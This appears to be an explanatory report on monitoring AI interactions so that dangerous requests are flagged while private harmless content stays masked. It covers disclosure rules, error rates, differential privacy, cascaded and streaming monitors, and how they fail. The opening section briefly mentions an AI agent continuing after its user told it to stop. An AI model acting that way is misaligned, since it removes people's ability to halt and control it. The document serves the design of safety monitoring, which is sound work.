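# Flagging dangerous content in AI interactions while masking the rest

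## What it means to flag the dangerous part and mask the rest

Companies that run AI models monitor them for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. They also look for misbehaviour by the models themselves, such as an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) carrying on after its user has told it to stop. Nearly all the traffic they search is harmless, and much of it is private. In masked monitoring, the people watching see only what software has flagged as dangerous or anomalous. The system has to find the dangerous part and hide everything else, and it can do either well while failing at the other.

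### One session, from prompt to output

Suppose a hospital employee sends an AI model 40 messages in an afternoon. Thirty-eight are ordinary work and contain patient details such as names, diagnoses, and medication lists for discharge letters. The other two don't involve patients. Message 17 asks for help finding a weak point in an insurance company's network, and message 31 asks for help getting in through it. A monitor should flag those two messages, and nobody at the AI company has a reason to read the other 38.

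When the employee sends a message, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the last layer's activations to work out the next token of its reply, adds that token to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. In a chat, the model's input normally includes the earlier messages as well as the new one, so by message 31 the model is processing an afternoon of patient details along with the request about the insurer.

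A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that scores interactions for danger. It can read the prompt before the model answers, the activations while the model computes, the reply as it comes out, or a stored record afterwards. The prompt alone shows what the employee asked for, but not whether the model helped. Only a monitor with access to earlier material can connect message 17 with message 31, or this session with one from last week. If it works from stored records, the reply may already have gone out. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes any monitor by three choices: which part of the interaction it reads, when it reads it, and how it scores it.

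The monitors in that benchmark read text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to recognise prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The probe reduces the activations from one middle layer to a single score, and the system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Probes are cheap because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. But using a probe doesn't mask private details, because the model computes its activations from the whole text, including any names and diagnoses.

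### Hidden from whom

A provider's promise to keep content hidden can have three strengths. The weakest is that the provider's staff cannot read the content. A stronger promise is that the provider's software cannot read it either. The strongest is that only the user can read it, which in the hospital case would also shut out the hospital's own administrators.

A company can promise that no employee will read a customer's text and still have software read it. Business customers who use AI models through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service can apply for "modified abuse monitoring." For approved customers, Microsoft stops storing prompts and outputs for abuse review, and its employees do not read them. AI models may still review both, and Microsoft can restrict a customer's access if they find signs of severe or recurring abuse. Under this arrangement, a program could read the sentence saying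 which of the hospital's patients has diabetes, though no person at Microsoft would see it.

OpenAI's Private Retention option divides review between people and machines in the same way but has the opposite storage policy. The company keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. So how long a provider keeps content is a poor guide to who or what reads it. This is also true of zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses once it has processed a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated safety systems still evaluate each interaction, and images that may show child sexual abuse still go to manual review.

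The first promise is much easier to keep than the second because a monitor has to read all 40 messages to pick out messages 17 and 31. In an ordinary service, the monitor and the model that answers both run on machines the provider controls. Hiding the text from the provider's software too means running both where the provider cannot inspect them, which requires special encryption or hardware.

How much the difference matters depends on what the software passes on. A program that reads 40 messages and reports two exposes very little today. But the provider can change what the program reports, and an intruder who takes control of it can read the other 38.

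The strongest promise, that only the employee can see the session, rules out all outside monitoring, so nobody else would learn of the attempt on the insurer. Masked monitoring therefore gives up that promise for the flagged part. It aims to keep everything else at least from the provider's staff, and some designs try to keep it from the provider's software as well.

### Counting errors and exposures

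In a hypothetical example, a monitor scores about a million interactions, 100 of them dangerous. Reviewers open every interaction it flags. To understand these, they also open 500 harmless, unflagged interactions from the same accounts.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Monitor flags | 90 | 1,000 |
| Monitor does not flag | 10 | 999,000 |
| A person reads the content | 90 | 1,500 |

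Recall is the share of dangerous interactions that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that it flags, 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are dangerous, 90 of 1,090, or about 8%. The exposure rate is the share of harmless interactions whose content a person sees, 1,500 in a million, or 0.15%.

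A monitor that is right about 99.9% of harmless traffic still produces a pile of flags that is mostly false alarms. The cause is rarity. If *p* is the share of all interactions that are dangerous, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

If the table had 10 dangerous interactions instead of 100, the same monitor's precision would drop below 1%. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark built to study it, so they avoid measures that shift with its frequency. They report recall with the false positive rate held under 10%. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but the limit is far too high for a large service. It would allow the monitor in the table to flag up to 100,000 harmless interactions.

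False alarms also cluster in ways that test data does not predict. Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons flagged people who were only discussing current events when developments in the Middle East put the subject in the news. A further automated step, which summarised groups of flagged conversations, correctly classified these conversations as harmless.

Exposure can change independently of the false positive rate. An automated second check like Anthropic's can lower exposure by clearing false alarms before anyone reads them. Exposure rises when reviewers read the text around a flag or read chats for some other purpose.

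The exposure rate also depends on what counts as one interaction. If the whole hospital session is one interaction, it is a dangerous one and the monitor was right to flag it, so a reviewer who reads all of it adds nothing to the exposure rate. If each message is counted separately, the monitor still made no mistake, but the same reviewer has read all 38 harmless messages. Masked monitoring should be measured by message, because counting by session leaves out this exposure.

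### Ordinary monitoring in late 2026

At the large AI companies, software makes the first pass. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each a Claude model prompted or trained to detect particular violations. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Some systems work in stages. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses 0.05% of production queries, and no one has to read a query for it to be refused.

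How much human reviewers may read after a flag varies considerably. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers of ChatGPT conversations assess the flagged content together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because software can detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. In the hospital session, a reviewer following that practice would see patient details. Under its standard arrangement for Foundry, Microsoft limits reviewers to material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern. They retrieve it by request number from secured workstations after a manager approves. Anthropic bars employees from reading conversations in its consumer products by default, with exceptions for chats that users share as feedback and for designated staff enforcing its usage policy.

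AI companies also have people read chats for reasons other than safety. OpenAI allows access to consumer content for customer support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that the prompts people read to improve the models can include sensitive personal information. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers see a subset of chats, which Google disconnects from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. If a user switches off the activity setting, future chats are not reviewed for product improvement, but they can still be reviewed to protect Google, its users or the public. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that users of Microsoft's Copilot cannot fully opt out of human review either, and that a chat about a diagnosis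 can remain personal after the name is removed.

Companies also limit how long they keep content, and a flag often extends the limit. When other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Google keeps chats for 72 hours when the activity setting is off, but it keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a 30-day limit for erasing chats that a consumer deletes. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A false positive can therefore keep a harmless conversation on file long after the user deletes it.

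### The two demands

For its most capable models, Anthropic has gone further and asked most business customers who previously had zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage. The rule took effect in June 2026, and since November Anthropic has applied it to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* makes a fair case for seeing more. Some attacks consist of hundreds of slightly different attempts, each unremarkable on its own. Espionage and data extortion campaigns show up only when a classifier can look across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the theft of a business customer's login credentials is hard to notice without a record of normal use. In the hospital case, message 17 on its own might come from someone studying network security. The session looks different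 once message 31 arrives, and different again if the account turns out to be stolen.

But retention also affects people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. The consumer policies deal with this problem partly by warning users. Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* advises care with health records. A hospital cannot follow that advice and still use the model for discharge letters, and its patients have no say because they are not the ones entering the information.

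The threshold affects both demands. Suppose the provider in the table lowers it, so that recall rises from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The monitor then catches five more dangerous interactions and flags 2,000 more harmless ones, or 400 for each extra catch. If reviewers read the whole session behind every flag, they read 2,000 more harmless private conversations. If they see only a category and a severity level, the same 2,000 errors expose far less, so the provider can accept a more sensitive monitor.

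## Deciding what a flag reveals, to whom, and at what score

Designers should decide what a flag will reveal before they train a monitor, because that determines what the monitor has to output. If reviewers will see single sentences, the monitor has to locate the sentence that raised the score, but if they will see only a category, one score for the whole session is enough. This decision is part of the disclosure rule, which sets what a flag reveals, to whom, and at what score.

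### From a label to an account history

After the monitor flags messages 17 and 31 of the hospital session, the two about breaking into the insurer's network, the provider could reveal anything from a short label to everything it has stored for the account.

| What the flag reveals | What a reviewer sees | Harmless messages exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | "Cyberattack, high" | 0 |
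| Span | The sentences about the insurer's network | 0 |
| Message | Messages 17 and 31 in full | 0 |
| Session | All 40 messages | 38 |
| Account history | Every session the provider has kept | 38, plus those in the other sessions |

Revealing only the flagged span can hide more than revealing the whole message. If the employee had pasted a discharge letter above the request in message 17, a rule that reveals whole messages would reveal the letter too. But message 31 refers back to the weak point from message 17, and a reviewer who sees only one sentence of message 31 may not be able to tell what the employee wants to get into. Masking can also hide context that would clear someone. If message 3 had mentioned that the insurer hired the employee to test its network, a reviewer who saw only messages 17 and 31 would not know.

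*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) describes a bundling problem, in which it is often hard to share one fact without sharing others because the recipient cannot trust or interpret the fact alone. For instance, a venue that only needs to know whether someone is old enough to enter sees everything on their driver's licence. A provider can reduce this problem by revealing content in steps. The reviewer sees the label first, opens the flagged messages if the label warrants it, and opens the rest of the session only after recording why those messages were not enough.

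A label also limits how much can leak. With 8 categories and 3 severities there are 24 possible alerts, and "no alert" makes 25 outcomes, so the result for one session can carry at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. A 500-character message stored at 8 bits per character takes 4,000 bits. The limit holds even if an intruder has rewritten the monitor, although the intruder could still use one bit to learn whether a particular patient has diabetes.

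The ceiling is easy to raise by accident. If the monitor issues a separate result for each of the 40 messages, the results for the session can carry about 186 bits. Including an exact time or an account name adds more, and a free-text explanation of the flag effectively removes the ceiling.

### Who receives the alert

The provider's safety staff can block the account and look for the same attack elsewhere, and they don't need patient names to do so. The hospital already holds the patients' records, so showing its security team the whole session would not expose them to a new institution. The hospital can also find out whether the employee had permission to test the insurer's network. But an employee who has asked the model about depression or a workplace dispute may have more to fear from the employer than from the provider. Alerts that give a category and severity, which providers began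 sending to business customers in 2026, reduce that risk too.

To check that the system follows its rule, an auditor needs counts, error rates and evidence of which software ran, and can test the monitor on invented sessions instead of real ones. The police need an identity and the words themselves, because a category alone is of little use to them. A mistaken report to the police can also do the most damage, so the rule should require the most certainty for these reports, and a person should decide whether to send them.

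Trask and colleagues use the term structured transparency for systems that enforce an agreement about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. They divide the task into five parts and illustrate each with a letter. The last column applies each part to masked monitoring.

| Part | In a letter | In masked monitoring |
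|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The monitor processes 40 messages without staff reading them |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Nobody can work back from the alert to the other 38 messages |
| Input verification | The signature | The alert comes from a real session on that account |
| Output verification | A wax seal | The approved monitor produced the alert |
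| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | No one party can change the categories, threshold or recipients |

These parts can conflict. An auditor who reads every session to check the monitor provides output verification but reduces input privacy, and somebody then has to watch the auditor. Cryptography can ease this problem by letting an auditor verify a computation without seeing its inputs. Copying is harder to deal with, because once the hospital or the police have the text of message 17, the provider has no technical means of controlling what they do with it. Trask and colleagues also warn that precise control over information does not make its use ethical. For example, a monitor that flags criticism of a government could satisfy all five parts.

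### Making harmless sessions look alike

Output privacy can be stated exactly. Let V(x) be the masked view of an input x, meaning everything a given observer can see, including alerts, counts and timing. Ideally, for any two harmless inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible views,

Pr[V(x) ∈ S] = Pr[V(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities cover any randomness in the system. If the equation holds, an observer cannot tell a session about a patient's diagnosis from a session about a recipe. The requirement does not limit what the system reveals about dangerous inputs.

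Every false positive breaks the requirement that harmless sessions look the same to an observer, because the flagged session looks different from the ones that passed. When Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier flagged people who were discussing the news, the flag itself revealed the subject of a lawful conversation. No useful monitor avoids all such errors, so a workable version of the requirement has to tolerate a few. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, two harmless sessions drawn at random from ordinary traffic will both produce "no alert" about 99.8% of the time. But that is an average, and someone who writes about nuclear policy or network security for a living will trigger far more than an equal share of the false alarms.

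Counts can identify people even when the alerts carry no names. A weekly total of self-harm alerts reveals little about any one person in a hospital with 5,000 employees, but much more about each person on a night shift of two. Timing can also identify people, because if an alert arrives seconds after a message, anyone who knows who was at the keyboard can tell who sent it. If a monitor takes longer to process long sessions, the processing time can reveal their length even when there is no alert. The provider can send reports of a fixed size at fixed times, but an hourly report may delay the warning of an attack in progress by up to an hour.

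Repeated queries are even more dangerous. Someone at the provider who can choose what the monitor looks for and rerun it on stored sessions could pick out one possibility from a million with twenty yes-or-no answers. The disclosure rule therefore has to cover who may add a category and how often anyone may rescore stored sessions.

Withholding an answer can also reveal information. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsogiannis and colleagues, 2017) describes a building that tracks its occupants everywhere except the smokers' lounge. If Alice asks where Bob is and gets no answer, she knows he is in the lounge, which the paper calls an exclusion attack. A monitoring system is open to the same attack if it shows reviewers everything except private material, because a reviewer who sees 38 messages withheld as medical learns what they were about. Masked monitoring instead hides text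 by default, so a hidden message could be about anything.

### Differential privacy

The usual formal tool for limiting such leaks is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. Call two databases D and D′ neighbours if they differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of outputs,

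Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0, the record does not change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, it can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 3, at most about 20 times as likely.

This works well for counts. Suppose an auditor wants the number of alerts at each hospital each day. Changing one session changes the count by at most one, so the provider can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero). At ε = 0.1, the published count will be off by 10 on average. An error that size hardly matters for a national total of 10,000, but it hides whether a small clinic had two alerts or none.

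Privacy loss adds up across queries. Thirty daily counts at ε = 0.1 give a combined ε of 3, so designers treat ε as a budget. *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) describes a search for one anomalous person that requests a noisy value for the highest anomaly score in each half of a group and stops when the budget runs out. With a budget of 1, the search gets about ten rounds if each round uses 0.1. Ten exact answers could single out one person among 1,024 by repeated halving, but noisy answers narrow the group less.

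A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless the provider also states ε, what counts as one record, and how many queries the budget covers. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US standards agency, identifies common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

Differential privacy suits counts but not flags, because it limits how much any one session can affect the output, and a flag is useful because it depends heavily on one session. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) shows how severe this conflict is. Suppose the right answer is "no anomaly" for one database and "anomaly" for a neighbouring one, and the procedure wrongly answers "anomaly" on the first with probability *a*. Differential privacy then allows it to answer "anomaly"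 on the second with probability at most e^ε × *a*, so its error there is at least 1 − e^ε × *a*. Lowering *a* therefore raises the minimum error on the second database, and at least one of the two errors must be 1/(1 + e^ε) or more. At ε = 0.1 that is 47.5%, close to the 50% error of random guessing.

The same inequality sets a minimum ε for an accurate monitor. A monitor that flags 90% of dangerous sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous session as a harmless one. If replacing a harmless session with a dangerous one counts as changing a single record, ε must be at least ln 900, or about 6.8, and a guarantee that weak protects hardly anyone.

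### Guarantees for only some people

One response is to keep the privacy guarantee for everyone except the people a search is meant to find. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, did this for searches of social networks. In their model, an agency starts with a known target, such as a terrorist or an infected patient, and follows contacts to find others. Everyone is either targeted or protected. The agency can learn which group a person belongs to only by investigating them, and it can investigate only a limited number of people. The private data are people's contacts.

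Their definition, protected differential privacy, keeps the inequality above but compares only networks that differ in the contacts of one protected person. The agency first follows contacts outward from known targets until it has found a whole connected cluster. To find the next cluster, it ranks the remaining people by how close they are to known targets, adds Laplace noise to the ranking and investigates them in the resulting order. The total privacy loss is (*k* − 1)ε for *k* clusters, however many people the agency investigates.

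Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors, with simulated targets. When one cluster was much larger than the rest, the noisy search found almost as many targets as an ordinary one. The gap was larger when the targets were spread over several fairly large clusters. In all the settings they tried, a protected person's data could at most double the probability of any outcome.

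Masked monitoring does suspiciously well by this definition, which limits what the output reveals but not how many people the agency examines. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could investigate everybody and publish only the targets. This would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because the published list would not depend on anyone's contacts. A monitor that reads every session and reports the dangerous ones has the same design. Kearns and colleagues rely on the cost of investigations and on social norms to limit how many people are examined, but software has made reading everyone's messages cheap.

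The model also assumes that investigations are always right and that a person's status is separate from the private data. Neither assumption holds in AI monitoring, where the monitor classifies sessions as dangerous or harmless from the private text and is sometimes wrong. The definition does not limit what observers can learn about a person's status, so it does not protect a harmless user whose session is flagged.

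A flag can leak information about other users when it depends on how a session compares with theirs. A request for help breaking into a network is dangerous whatever other users are doing, but a monitor may also flag a session because it is unusual for the account or the customer. If the monitor flags the only session at a clinic that mentions cancer drugs, the recipient learns that nobody else there asks about them.

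Asif and colleagues deal with relative anomalies by using the data to determine who gets protection. In their main example, a record is anomalous if at most β records, counting itself, lie within a distance *r* of it. A record is "sensitive" if it is normal, or if adding or removing up to *k* records would make it normal. Their definition, sensitive privacy, gives every sensitive record the full guarantee of differential privacy. Protection then weakens as a record becomes more of an outlier. This also protects borderline cases, which a fixed list of protected people would not.

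On 284,807 credit card transactions at ε = 0.1, the sensitively private method found 99.7% of the anomalies, while the best differentially private method found 52.5%. On smaller datasets, the sensitively private method raised many false alarms, with a precision of 31% on thyroid records and 20% on mammography records. These scores measure agreement with the non-private version of the same distance test, not detection of real fraud or disease. Asif and colleagues also assume that a trusted party holds all the data, so their guarantee limits what the answers reveal but not what that party can read.

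One-sided differential privacy, proposed by Doudalis and colleagues, protects only records that a policy marks as sensitive. To guard against exclusion attacks, it also withholds some non-sensitive records. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) studies a version that releases each non-sensitive record with probability 1 − e^(−ε) and never releases a sensitive one. In masked monitoring, the harmless sessions are the sensitive records, so the system would have to withhold flags on some dangerous sessions at random. It would report fewer than 10% of dangerous sessions at ε = 0.1 and would need an ε of 2.3 to report 90%.

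That trade-off is not worthwhile, since few people are harmed when an observer infers that their session was probably harmless. For individual flags, a small fixed set of possible alerts and a low false positive rate protect people better than noise does. Differential privacy is better suited to the totals that a provider publishes or gives to an auditor. Even then, its guarantee against exclusion attacks assumes that the observer knows of no links between records. In the extreme case, described by Doudalis and colleagues, an observer knows that either all the records are sensitive or none are, and can learn which from one noisy count. Messages from the same afternoon on the same ward are also closely linked, so a provider should treat each session or account, rather than each message, as one record.

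### Ten million sessions a day

The rule also has to work at the scale of a real service. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly compared classifiers at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The provider's monitor would produce 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones a day, so its precision would be about 0.9%. A reviewer who opened every flagged session would read more than 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

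Raising recall to 100% would add only ten true flags and leave precision at 1%. Reducing false positives would raise precision far more. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reaches the same conclusion about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, where the false alarm rate limits performance.

Suppose an automated second stage uses a slower, more capable model to recheck every flagged session, and keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to 46%. If people open only the sessions that pass both stages, they read about 100 harmless sessions a day instead of 10,000. However, the second stage misses four or five more dangerous sessions a day, on top of the ten that the first stage missed.

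*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general arithmetic, which is simplest in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a session is dangerous are 100 to 9,999,900. Each stage multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate. The first stage multiplies them by 0.9/0.001, or 900, and the second by 0.95/0.01, or 95. The final odds are about 0.86 to 1, which is the same 46%.

Multiplying in this way assumes that, among harmless sessions and separately among dangerous ones, a mistake by the first stage doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely. This assumption often fails because the harmless sessions that the first stage wrongly flags are the ones that look dangerous, such as a novelist's heist scene or a nurse's question about lethal doses, and the second stage is more likely to flag them too. If the second stage's 1% was measured on ordinary harmless traffic, it is probably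 too low for harmless traffic the first stage has already flagged.

To calculate the damage, suppose the second stage repeats the first stage's mistake on some share of the false flags and clears 99% of the others.

| Share of mistakes repeated | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Even 10% undoes most of the benefit. At 100%, the second stage clears no false alarms but still discards a few real ones.

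Language models tend to share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

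Adding models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. None of these experiments tested safety monitors, so they cannot supply the figure for the table, but they make zero an implausible assumption.

*Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs materially from the first, such as a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. Since Kim and colleagues found that models from different providers share errors, a different kind of evidence looks like a better choice than a different provider. For example, the first stage could be a probe on activations and the second a model that reads the text, though only a test on flagged sessions can show how independent the two are.

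The first stage also caps recall, since the second checks only what the first forwards. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this on web requests, using a type of attack absent from the training data. The main detector alone caught 99% of these attacks. When a simple text-pattern model screened the traffic first and forwarded the most suspicious 20%, the pair caught 19%. With a small language model as the first stage, the pair caught 79%. With a first stage trained only on normal traffic, the pair caught 97%, but on a set of recent real attacks the same pair caught 73%, against 98% for the main detector alone. A provider that adds a cheap first stage to save money should therefore measure recall for the whole system, on kinds of misuse that the first stage was not trained on.

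### Moving the threshold with severity

Wherever the provider sets the threshold, it trades dangerous sessions missed against innocent people exposed. Suppose a session has probability *p* of being dangerous. Let L be the harm that revealing a dangerous session would prevent, and C the harm done by revealing a harmless one. Revealing it is worthwhile when *p* × L exceeds (1 − *p*) × C, which means when

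*p* > C / (C + L).

L depends on severity, and C depends on how much is revealed. In the example below, wrongly revealing a label causes 1 unit of harm, a message 10 units, and a whole session 100 units.

| What the flag reveals | C | Threshold when L is 1,000 | Threshold when L is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Message | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Session | 100 | 9% | 0.1% |

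On these numbers, a 0.9% chance that a session is dangerous, the average among first-stage flags in the example, justifies revealing only a label for the less severe category, but the whole session for the more severe one. The calculation assumes that revealing that much is necessary to prevent the harm. If blocking the account based on a label would stop the attack, opening the session is not justified at any score.

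A provider that lowers the threshold should evaluate the additional sessions this flags, not the average across all flagged sessions. In the previous section's example, a lower threshold added 400 false flags for each additional dangerous session it caught, so the change is worthwhile only if preventing the harm from one such session justifies 400 mistaken disclosures.

A serious weakness of the formula is that a large enough L would justify reading everybody's sessions. In the example, where 0.001% of all sessions are dangerous, the formula would allow a label on a session of average risk if all the dangerous ones belonged to the graver category. The formula also requires true probabilities, which a monitor's raw scores are not. Developers can adjust scores to match observed frequencies, but for the gravest categories they have few real cases to learn from.

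For that reason, more severe dangers should first get a lower threshold for another software check, where a false positive mostly uses computing time. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a system that sends borderline cases to a more expensive classifier. Widening the borderline range reduces missed danger but raises computing costs. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 on either side sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the second classifier, while a margin of 0.15 sends scores from 0 to 0.30. A provider could use a wide margin for weapons and a narrow one for spam, and still limit how many harmless sessions human reviewers may open each day.

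For less severe categories, the provider can also wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. In masked monitoring, the system could require several matches before it reveals anything. That would suit a suspected spammer, whose next message will provide more evidence and do little harm, but not the hospital session, where the employee could be inside the insurer's network before a third match.

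## Finding dangerous content in prompts, outputs and whole sessions

The more text a monitor scores as a unit, the less precisely it can locate dangerous content. If it gives one score to a prompt and its reply, it can flag the exchange but not a sentence within it. Scoring every word lets it flag the sentence, but it often has too little context to determine what the sentence means. Reading the whole session provides that context but requires the monitor to process all the private information in it.

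### Judging a whole exchange

The simplest monitors, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, read a finished prompt or reply and score it for each kind of harm. The API is a classifier that other companies can call from their own software. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm. OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds behind the flags, so a provider that bases a disclosure rule on this classifier should set its own thresholds on the scores.

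Developers fix the categories of such a classifier when they train it. A policy-prompted monitor is a language model that receives the rules as text every time it runs, so the provider can change the policy by editing the text. The prompt template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) lists the unsafe categories, gives the conversation and asks for a verdict on the last message only. The model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, list the violated categories on the second. This format also suits masked monitoring, because the monitor can use 30 earlier messages to understand message 31 and still return only a verdict and any violated categories. Software should discard any output that doesn't fit the format, because it could contain private details such as a patient's name.

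*SalamahBench* (2026) describes some guard models (language models trained specifically to detect harmful text) that classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial cases can go to a second software check, like other borderline scores.

Small guard models do at least as well as larger general-purpose ones. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on complete replies using the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Averaged over five benchmarks, the paper's own small monitor scored 88.7%, and two other guard models, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, scored 88.5% and 88.3%. Without extra training, GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.7%.

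A guard model can score well on benchmarks and still raise too many false alarms to be workable. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, tested five guard models on two sets of prompts that it treated as harmless. The models flagged under 1% of the simple instructions in one set, but between 5% and 15% of the prompts from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. Even at 5%, a service with 10 million single-prompt sessions a day would get 500,000 false flags daily. The test is somewhat harsh, because these models cover broad categories that a provider might never report to anyone, and it counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as flags. Still, a provider would need much stricter thresholds, or a good second stage, before using such a model to select what people read.

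### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Chatbots usually display a reply as they produce it. A monitor that waits for the end either lets harmful text through or keeps the user waiting. An ordinary classifier works badly on partial replies because it was trained on complete ones. When Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried this with their largest classifier in *From Judgment to Interference*, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies) fell from 93% on complete replies to 79% on partial ones.

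Their own streaming monitor works as follows:

1. The AI model produces the next token of its reply.
2. The monitor, a second language model, reads that token together with the prompt and the reply so far, and gives the token a score *c* between 0 and 1.
3. If *c* is at least a threshold θ, the token counts as harmful.
4. Once *k* tokens have counted as harmful, the system stops the reply.

Waiting for several harmful tokens prevents a single alarming word from ending a harmless reply. As Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. The monitor in *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reads activations and averages its scores over several tokens for the same reason.

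To train a monitor like this, developers need examples with the harmful words marked, and marking them by hand is expensive. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model split replies into sentences and label each one, then used software to mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences. The resulting dataset has 29,000 prompts and replies. Even when a harmful prompt had produced a harmful reply, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were labelled harmful, so revealing a whole flagged reply exposes a lot of harmless text. One reply in the dataset answers requests to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, break into someone's email and suggest a breakfast. The labels mark only the part about email, as masked monitoring requires.

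During training, a second scorer rates the complete reply, and the monitor is penalized if this rating conflicts with the token scorer's, for example if the reply is rated harmful but none of its tokens are. This trains the token scorer to predict whether a reply will turn out to be harmful. The largest version reached a macro F1 of 97%. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply to detect it.

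These results show that the monitor stopped the right replies. Li and colleagues did not measure whether it marked the right words, which would matter more to a reviewer who sees only those words. The monitor also did much worse on other data. In *PGuard*'s tests, the monitor scored an F1 of 0.97 on its own dataset but averaged 0.78 over eight datasets.

| Monitor | When it judges | Average F1 on replies | Harmless WildChat replies flagged |
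|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | After the whole reply | 0.88 | 4.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | After the whole reply | 0.87 | 3.9% |
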